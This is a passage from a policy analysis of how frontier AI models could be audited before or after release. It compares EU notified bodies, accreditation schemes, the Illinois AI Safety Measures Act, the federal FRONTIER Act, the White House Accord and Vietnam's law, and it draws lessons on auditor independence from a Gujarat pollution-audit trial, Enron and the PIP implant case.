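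Staffing would also be difficult. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that some audits would need up to a dozen people to investigate a single threat. An audit of four threats would then occupy 48 people. If six developers each released four major models a year and each audit took four weeks, a team of 48 would have 96 weeks of work. If a team can work 46 weeks a year, the EU would need just over two teams, or about 100 people, even with releases spread evenly. In practice releases come in bursts, as Google's did in autumn 2026, so the EU would need more.

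Few people have the skills to audit foundation models, and the AI Act's independence rules would exclude some of them. Article 31 bars a notified body from helping to design or market the systems it assesses, and from consultancy that could compromise its independence. An evaluator that also advises developers on their safeguards would have to give up one or the other. The same article requires permanent access to enough qualified staff, so a firm could not rely on hiring a few academics each time a model needed an audit.

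Notified bodies already have a duty of confidentiality, but auditing a foundation model can expose them to more dangerous information than certifying a lift, including instructions for making a pathogen. Stein and colleagues suggest requiring security clearances for grey-box and white-box audits of highly capable models. In Europe, nationality could complicate this, because most of the leading developers are American and the US government might object to foreign certifiers examining their weights. If the auditors did not work at the developer's premises, the AI Office could run one protected facility for all the notified bodies, which would cost less than several separate ones and give thieves fewer places to attack.

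The AI Act's rules on updates would need the most adaptation. A certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and five for AI in a product, longer than most foundation models stay in use. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but for systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the developer planned and described at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The developer of a foundation model could also describe its routine retraining in advance, and a short standard test after each update could confirm that the model had stayed within the plan. But retraining for one purpose can change a model's behaviour elsewhere, so the test would have to cover more than the behaviour the developer meant to change.

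### Other ways to license an auditor

Accreditation is the most established alternative. A national accreditation body examines a certifier, watches some of its audits and reassesses it periodically. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 17065 to certifiers of products, processes and services. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements to 17021-1, such as knowledge of AI, for certifiers of AI management systems.

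Accredited certifiers assess companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI responsibly. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification. The certificate shows that a company has procedures for identifying and handling risks, but it is little evidence of whether a particular model can help with a cyberattack. A certificate for a specific model would fit better under ISO/IEC 17065, but the certifier would need criteria that nobody has yet agreed on. A company can release a model without either certificate unless a law makes one a condition of sale.

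Brundage and colleagues propose closer supervision of the auditors, based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that the US Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit public companies, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can fine or bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, oversees it. For AI, a similar nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of the standards. Brundage and colleagues also want several grades of accreditation with endorsements for specialities, so that a firm could qualify to test cybersecurity without claiming expertise in biology.

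Accreditation focuses on whether an auditor can do good work, whereas PCAOB inspectors review finished audits to see whether the auditor did it. An equivalent body for AI could rerun some of the tests behind a favourable report. It would need its own technical staff and access to the exact version of the model that the auditor examined, which the developer would have to preserve. The inspection might come months after the model's release, too late to prevent it, but it would make future audits more careful.

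Another approach would have private organisations compete to supervise developers. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators to achieve them, and requires companies to buy the services of one. Fathom, a US nonprofit, has promoted a voluntary version in which a state licenses "independent verification organisations". A developer that earned approval from one would gain some protection in lawsuits, for instance a presumption that it had taken reasonable care.

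Competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for a legislature. They could also compete by being lenient, and the state would find this hard to detect because, when the disasters to be prevented are rare, careless and careful verifiers may both go years with no failures. If verification is voluntary, a developer can also release an unverified model and accept the greater legal risk, which might not deter a wealthy company or one that expects no lawsuits.

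Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more centralised arrangement in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes as a private, industry-funded body that polices Wall Street under the SEC's oversight. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (2026), Hassabis describes an American standards body for AI that would be funded mostly by the industry and whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would decide which models count as "frontier" by their scores on benchmarks that it kept up to date. It would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test these models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

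At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This would apply to foreign models and to those with published weights, while less capable models would be exempt. Hassabis expects the body to revise its tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the tests initially, but the body would later create secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

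The comparison with FINRA is loose. FINRA mainly licenses and disciplines brokerage firms and their staff, and does not approve every investment they sell. A compulsory test of each frontier model would be closer to medicines regulation. Hassabis also does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory, or by when. Developers would fund the body and help design its first tests, so they might prolong the voluntary stage indefinitely.

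According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release from its first day. This would remove the risk that testing stays voluntary permanently, but the agency would have to make binding decisions before anyone had shown that its tests predict harm. As a compromise, the law could set a date when voluntary testing becomes compulsory, and let the agency block a release before then only on strong evidence of danger.

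By September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers cannot change how companies behave unless other things are in place, including measurement standards, a way to tell the relevant outsiders about failed tests, and a duty to fix the problems.

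### Who should run the most sensitive tests

Stein and colleagues argue that governments should not leave all the work to licensed private auditors. They compared audit arrangements in nine fields, mostly in the United States, including aircraft safety, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio equipment, medical software and company accounts. They rated each field on several factors, such as the harm a failure could do to bystanders, how uncertain the risks were, how hard it was to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the auditor's information was. They also considered how concentrated the market was.

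Public bodies do more of the auditing in fields where the potential harm is greater and the information is more sensitive. Governments are heavily involved in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, for example. Private auditors do most of the work on radio equipment and company accounts, where there are also many more products or firms to check.

Stein and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding who should conduct each type of AI audit. The government would first ask how critical the audit is, and then who could do it efficiently, given the number of audits and the skills required. Public bodies, or specialists they appoint, would run grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks such as threats to national security. Private firms under public supervision would handle most audits of governance and security, along with standard benchmark tests that need only black-box access. Because there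 are few frontier developers, even a slow-moving public body might be able to manage the number of sensitive tests.

A public body would also learn from its access. In several fields, including aviation and medical products, regulators learned enough from direct involvement to write better guidelines, and private auditors could then take over some of the work. Public testing of AI models might likewise be a temporary stage that produces the standards notified bodies now lack.

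The evidence for this division is limited. Nine cases can show that governments tend to audit dangerous industries themselves, but not that this makes the industries safer. Stein and colleagues did not measure how well each arrangement worked. They assumed that an arrangement would be effective if it suited the conditions in its field. Some of their measures are also crude. They gauged uncertainty about risk by the length of ISO standards and the share still under development, and public concern by the number of news search results.

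A more practical objection to public auditors is capacity. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of them, many of them technical specialists. At the US Food and Drug Administration, specialists make up more than 70% of auditing teams. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that public bodies have less flexible resources than private firms. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly so that society does not depend entirely on governments for expertise and speed. A public body could appoint outside specialists for particular tests, but it would still need enough staff of its own to recognise poor work.

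Governments buy AI for their armed forces and want their national companies to succeed, so a public tester might face pressure to pass a domestic model or fail a foreign one. Brundage and colleagues ask for auditors free of political as well as commercial influence. Stein and colleagues rate public bodies as highly independent but describe their ratings as idealised.

The depth of access also does not always match the sensitivity of the work. A black-box test may produce working instructions for a weapon, while a white-box test for political bias may reveal nothing dangerous. A security audit can show a thief how to reach the weights, and Stein and colleagues accept that some security audits are too sensitive for the private market. It would be more consistent to assign each test according to the harm its results could cause if they leaked.

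The AI Act already sets a small precedent by having a public authority replace the notified body when police or immigration services will use a biometric system. A law on foundation models could similarly have the AI Office test models for risks of biological weapons and serious cyberattacks, and have accredited firms audit the company's governance. It would also have to specify what happens when a model passes the tests but the company fails the audit, or the reverse.

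## What current laws and commitments require

No US law requires a developer to pass an outside audit before releasing a foundation model. Illinois comes closest, requiring yearly audits starting in 2028. Six companies have made a voluntary commitment to the White House to hire auditors by the end of 2026. California and New York regulate the same developers without requiring an audit, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would go further.

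### Whom and what Illinois audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after those of California and New York, and the first to require an independent audit. Representative Daniel Didech had filed an earlier bill in February 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025), which included a yearly report by a third-party auditor. The 2026 bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk SLG, a news site on state and local government.

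The Act defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Only large frontier developers need an audit, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among them. A company that first qualifies after the law's start date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

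The compute count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, so a model trained with less computing power would fall outside the framework and most of the audit, even if an earlier model had made its developer subject to the Act.

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act. Most of that section concerns the frontier AI framework, a public document in which the developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and uses outside assessors. It must also explain how the developer considers test results when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The state sets no limits on capability, so the auditor applies whatever limits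 the developer has set for itself.

The auditor must also check compliance with several other duties in Section 10. A developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must not make materially false statements about these risks. The auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every safety incident within 72 hours, because that duty is in Section 15.

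The Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Harm that a chatbot causes gradually over many separate conversations does not count.

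### The Illinois auditor and its access

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, although the field has not yet agreed on standards for auditing frontier models.

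Illinois has no process for deciding which auditors meet these requirements. It does not license auditors, require accreditation or inspect their work, and a developer does not need the state's approval to choose one. An accounting firm that had hired a few AI safety researchers might qualify. If the state's Attorney General disagreed, they would probably sue the developer for failing to have a proper audit, perhaps after the auditor had already reported.

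The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. This clearly covers test reports and records of release decisions. It is less clear whether "materials" includes the model itself, and the access clause does not mention interviews with staff. An auditor who wanted to rerun a hacking test might have to argue that access to the model was necessary to check compliance with the framework. The developer could reply that its own logs were enough. The Act has no procedure for settling this dispute quickly.

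For security, a developer may also require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict taking notes, copying files or keeping them afterwards. These rules protect trade secrets and dangerous information, but an auditor who can't keep copies will find it harder to defend a critical finding later. A second auditor would also have difficulty checking the first one's work.

### What the state and the public see

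The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the framework. The report lists the people who took part, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they reviewed, so a reader can tell whether the auditor tested anything or only read documents.

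Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

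Illinois officials can request the report, but the Act allows the developer to make the same redactions for them. It does not name anyone to review whether a redaction was justified. Officials might obtain the full text in other ways, such as during a lawsuit, so the Act exempts unredacted reports, and any of the auditor's working papers that reach the state, from freedom of information requests. Ordinarily, though, only the developer and the auditor would see the complete findings.

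### Why the Illinois audit does not hold back a release

The Illinois Act requires a yearly outside audit that is not tied to the release of any model. A developer must also publish a transparency report before or at the same time as a release, but it writes that report itself. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reported that the law forces the largest AI companies to prove that their most powerful systems are safe before the public gets them, but the Act contains no such requirement.

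According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit provisions take effect a year later. The Act requires a large developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The 30-day limit for publication starts only when the developer receives the report. If a company released a model in February 2028 after skipping a test it had promised in its framework, the auditor might not discover this until September. If the company then published the report in October, the model would have been on sale for eight months.

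The Attorney General can sue a company that fails to follow its own framework, because that failure violates the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The Act does not expressly let the state suspend a model or order its withdrawal, and people harmed by a model cannot sue under it.

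A developer could also avoid a violation by changing its framework. Suppose the framework forbids releasing any model that scores above a set limit on a hacking test, and a new model exceeds that limit. The company could raise the limit, release the model, and publish the new framework with a justification up to 30 days after the change. An auditor would have to accept the higher limit if the company had followed the Act's procedure, though the published justification might embarrass the company.

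One provision of the Act does work as a condition of release. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts for officials, but does not cover the model's safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

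### The audit clauses that California and New York dropped

Apart from the audit duty in Illinois's SB 315, that law is very similar to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). All three require large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of the audit duty in the California or New York law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the difference as a move from disclosure to independent verification. In California and New York, a developer may report either that outsiders helped to assess a model or that none did.

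In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. From 2026, it would have required developers of these models to hire a third-party auditor every year to check their compliance. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

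Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, introduced the narrower SB 53 in 2025. A July version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the clause in September, shortly before passing the bill. New York's RAISE Act also originally required a yearly third-party audit, but its sponsors dropped the requirement before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. The version that passed still prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and made the law similar to SB 53.

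The abandoned audits would each have reviewed the developer once a year, as the Illinois audit will, rather than before a release. The lost prohibitions on unreasonable risk matter more than the lost audits to anyone who wants a rule that can hold back a release. Under those prohibitions, the developer would still have judged the risk first, and the state could have challenged that judgement in court. An audit before release could have supplied independent evidence for the judgement, but neither state combined such an audit with its prohibition.

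### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would add a licensed outside assessor with a broader task. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with three Democrats and two other Republicans. It grew out of a longer and broader discussion draft from June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that draft ran to 269 pages and also dealt with jobs, cybersecurity and research, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. There had been no further action by September.

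The bill would require large developers to get a yearly outside compliance audit, under provisions that closely follow the Illinois text. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by a new Under Secretary in the Department of Commerce. Like the Illinois audit, both requirements would apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

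| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of company covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| What the assessor checks | Compliance with Section 10, including the developer's own framework | Compliance with the framework, which must meet federal minimum requirements | Whether the framework, governance and safeguards are adequate |
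| How often | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly, starting within a year of enactment | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who may do it | A competent third party without financial ties | A competent third party without financial ties | A licensed organisation independent of the AI industry |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary | Materials, records, staff and systems, in good time | The same, with any material limits described in the report |
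| Who receives the report | The developer, which sends the state a redacted copy | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| Effect of a bad result on release | None | None directly | The assessor must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model |

The compliance audit would be stricter than the Illinois version because the federal government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could no longer satisfy its auditor with an almost empty one. The daily penalties would also be heavier, at up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A company that put off its audit for a month could owe about $30 million. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance.

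Licensed verification is harder than checking compliance. An IVO would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, the IVO would have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of an engineered epidemic. The bill provides no method for this comparison. Applicants for a licence would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified later proved inadequate.

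After an IVO recommended corrections, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do. The IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether this was enough, and the developer would pass that opinion to the Under Secretary. The bill itself does not require the developer to carry out the corrections, though federal rules could specify when it must. The bill also does not require a developer to wait for the next report before releasing a new model. If the IVO concluded that new capabilities invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to submit a supplementary report, but the model might already be on sale by then.

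The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, but would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer the case within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

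This arrangement puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a strict pre-market audit puts it on the developer. The difference is greatest when the evidence is poor. If an IVO could not tell whether a model could design a pathogen, it would have grounds to criticise the developer's tests, but the Secretary might not have grounds for an emergency order.

The bill covers internal use, which a rule covering only models on the market could miss. However, its compute, revenue and spending thresholds could become less useful as training grows more efficient, because the Under Secretary could raise them but not lower them, even if much cheaper models became just as dangerous. A start-up that had spent several billion dollars on AI but earned less than $50 million would also escape both checks. Licensed verification might start late, because the duty begins a year after the Under Secretary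 first licenses an organisation that can take on a client.

The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from imposing their own duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that state officials have designated as equivalent. The federal document must require independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, along with comparable incident reporting. A developer that chose this option and broke the federal rules would still violate the Illinois Act. If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act with its ban on state rules, the ban might remove the Illinois audit duty and, with it, the need for this option.

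### Bills and negotiations in the Senate

In mid-September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

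On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill on mandatory safety reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. He requested unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The objection stopped the bill that day without a vote, so it does not show how many senators would have supported it. Warner said he would keep pushing for the bill.

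Warner had also introduced a bill in July that would require a waiting period before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) explains that a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, its model weights and technical details at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model remained available. As PolicyRisk describes the bill, the developer would have to hand over the model, but the model would not have to pass a test. The NSA would get more access and time than outside evaluators usually do, but it is a government agency, not an independent auditor.

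The July bill also has no compute threshold. It defines a frontier model as one that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, public health or safety (U.S. Senate, 2026). As with any capability threshold, a developer might have to test its model to find out whether the law applies.

### The White House Accord

On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of the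 message to the companies as "police yourselves".

The accord initially had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company committed that by 31 December 2026 it would hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

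The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the minimum standards are due. They could use that time to learn how the companies operate, but they can't audit compliance with standards that do not yet exist. Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The December commitments also do not specify what the auditors may see, whether they will test models, or who will read their reports. None of the dated commitments makes a release depend on an auditor's conclusion.

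The accord may create demand for auditors a year earlier than Illinois law would, and give them experience inside the companies before the Illinois audits begin. But it would not satisfy the Illinois provision on equivalent federal rules, which applies only if a federal document requires audits. A company that hired an auditor under the accord would still need one that met the Illinois conditions in 2028, though the same firm could do both jobs if it had no financial interest in the company.

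Some developers also let the government test models before release. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, reached voluntary agreements with several leading companies. An executive order later formalised the option of such reviews, according to the accounting firm EY. Unlike the yearly audits in Illinois, these tests come early enough to influence a release. But a government body does the testing, and developers can decline.

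### Vietnam's assessment before use

Vietnam comes closer to the strict form of the proposal, though its requirements apply to AI systems, not models. The National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. Providers must show that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements before it goes into use, and again after significant changes. A recognised outside organisation must assess any system on a list set by the prime minister. Providers of other high-risk systems may do the assessment themselves or hire an outside assessor.

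Like the EU's AI Act, the law applies this duty to finished systems with dangerous uses. A hospital system built on a foundation model could need a certificate, but the developer selling general access to that model would not need one for the model itself. If ten listed systems used the same model, assessors might examine all ten products without anyone having to audit the model they share.

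## Who pays the auditor and who controls the report

Illinois will let a developer choose its auditor, pay the fee and redact the report. The companies in the White House Accord are also hiring their own auditors. Auditors in many other industries work on similar terms. They can do honest work for a paying client, but the client has several ways to influence what they find and what others learn.

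### How dependence distorts an audit

The developer's influence starts with the choice of auditor. A developer can ask several firms how they would test a model and report an ambiguous result, then hire the one that seems most lenient. This can bias the outcome even if nobody lies. Suppose five honest firms differ in strictness, and only the most lenient would pass a particular model. If a regulator picked the firm at random, the model would have a one-in-five chance of passing. If the developer picks and knows the firms' reputations, the model will pass. Strict firms also lose business over time, which gives the others a reason to be lenient.

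Once hired, an auditor could lose future fees by criticizing the developer. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the client for five years. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, it would cost the auditor an average of $3 million in lost profit. If a misleading report had only a 2% chance of being exposed, the penalty would have to exceed $150 million to make honesty more profitable. If inspectors rechecked one report in five and always caught the misleading ones, a penalty of just over $15 million would be enough.

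Few auditors make this calculation consciously. Psychological research by Bazerman and colleagues suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial even if they try. An auditor may sincerely come to see an unclear test result the client's way.

An audit with a narrow scope can produce a favourable report even if no one softens a finding. For example, an auditor might correctly conclude that a model cannot help make a biological weapon, but not test whether it can help with hacking because the contract did not cover that. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake such a report for a general endorsement. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules about who may provide it, but the warning applies to any auditor whose client sets the scope.

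A client that controls publication can cut, delay or withhold the findings. If a developer has 30 days to approve a report and releases the model on day 10, customers may use it for nearly three weeks before they read about a serious fault. Auditors who expect cuts may leave contentious points out of the draft to avoid an argument.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence about these incentives comes from a two-year randomised trial of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to send the state's pollution control board a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler fumes.

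The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But auditors and factories told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take and analyse the samples. The researchers inferred that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

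The trial covered 473 factories, most of them textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. Each factory in the new system had to accept an auditor the researchers chose at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), nearly twice what factories under the old system reported paying. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

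Towards the end, the engineers also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system. The table compares the two groups. Particulates are the fine solid particles in boiler smoke.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

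Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the particulate limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the new system.

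The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one. Most of the improvement was in wastewater, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping these reduces the estimated effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine. Even so, the evidence that auditors became more honest is stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

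The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee alone would not stop a factory from paying for a false report, and a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get hired if back-checks were the only change.

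### What carries over to AI

The most relevant finding for AI is that firms working under both systems reported differently when the factory no longer chose and paid them, even though they had the same staff and licences in both groups of factories. A law that only checked auditors' competence and character would miss this problem. Gujarat already limited repeat audits and threatened auditors with decertification, yet 29% of readings were false. Illinois likewise relies on written independence rules, with no routine inspection of the auditors' work.

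Measurement is harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, where the legal limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre and a second team could measure the same chimney the following week. A second team could also repeat a hacking test on an AI model. But without an agreed limit between safe and dangerous scores, a biased auditor could report every score accurately and still draw a conclusion that suited the client.

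Credit ratings are a closer comparison to model audits because both depend on judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This suggests that payment can also affect expert opinions, which are harder to check than a pollution reading, although the study was not a randomised trial.

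Another difference is that there are few AI developers and auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms to assign in the first year, while only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model in depth. Back-checks are easier to adapt, because one audit of a model contains many separate tests. A second team could repeat a random fifth of those tests, and the first auditor would not know in advance which ones.

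The factories also had reason to fear an honest report. In the year before the trial, the pollution board had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them. Duflo and colleagues expected factories to reduce pollution only if penalties would cost more than cleaning up. More truthful audits may therefore have little effect on AI releases unless a bad finding can lead to a penalty for the developer, such as losing permission to sell the model.

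### Enron and PIP

Enron's collapse shows how audits can fail even in an industry with much older rules. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company, until it went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services. The Powers report (2002), an investigation for Enron's own board, found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million beyond its normal audit fees for advice on deals with partnerships that Enron later had to account for differently, so Andersen was in effect checking its own advice.

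Fear of losing the client may have made this worse. Documents that congressional investigators released in 2002 show that Andersen partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year. Andersen kept Enron. Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist, had objected to some of Enron's methods, and the firm took him off Enron matters after the company complained. An AI auditor that also designs a developer's safeguards would have a similar conflict, which Desai wants assessors to disclose before they begin.

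The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. PIP paid TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, which certified PIP's quality system. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice recorded that TÜV inspectors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never looked at the company's business records or had an implant examined. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it.

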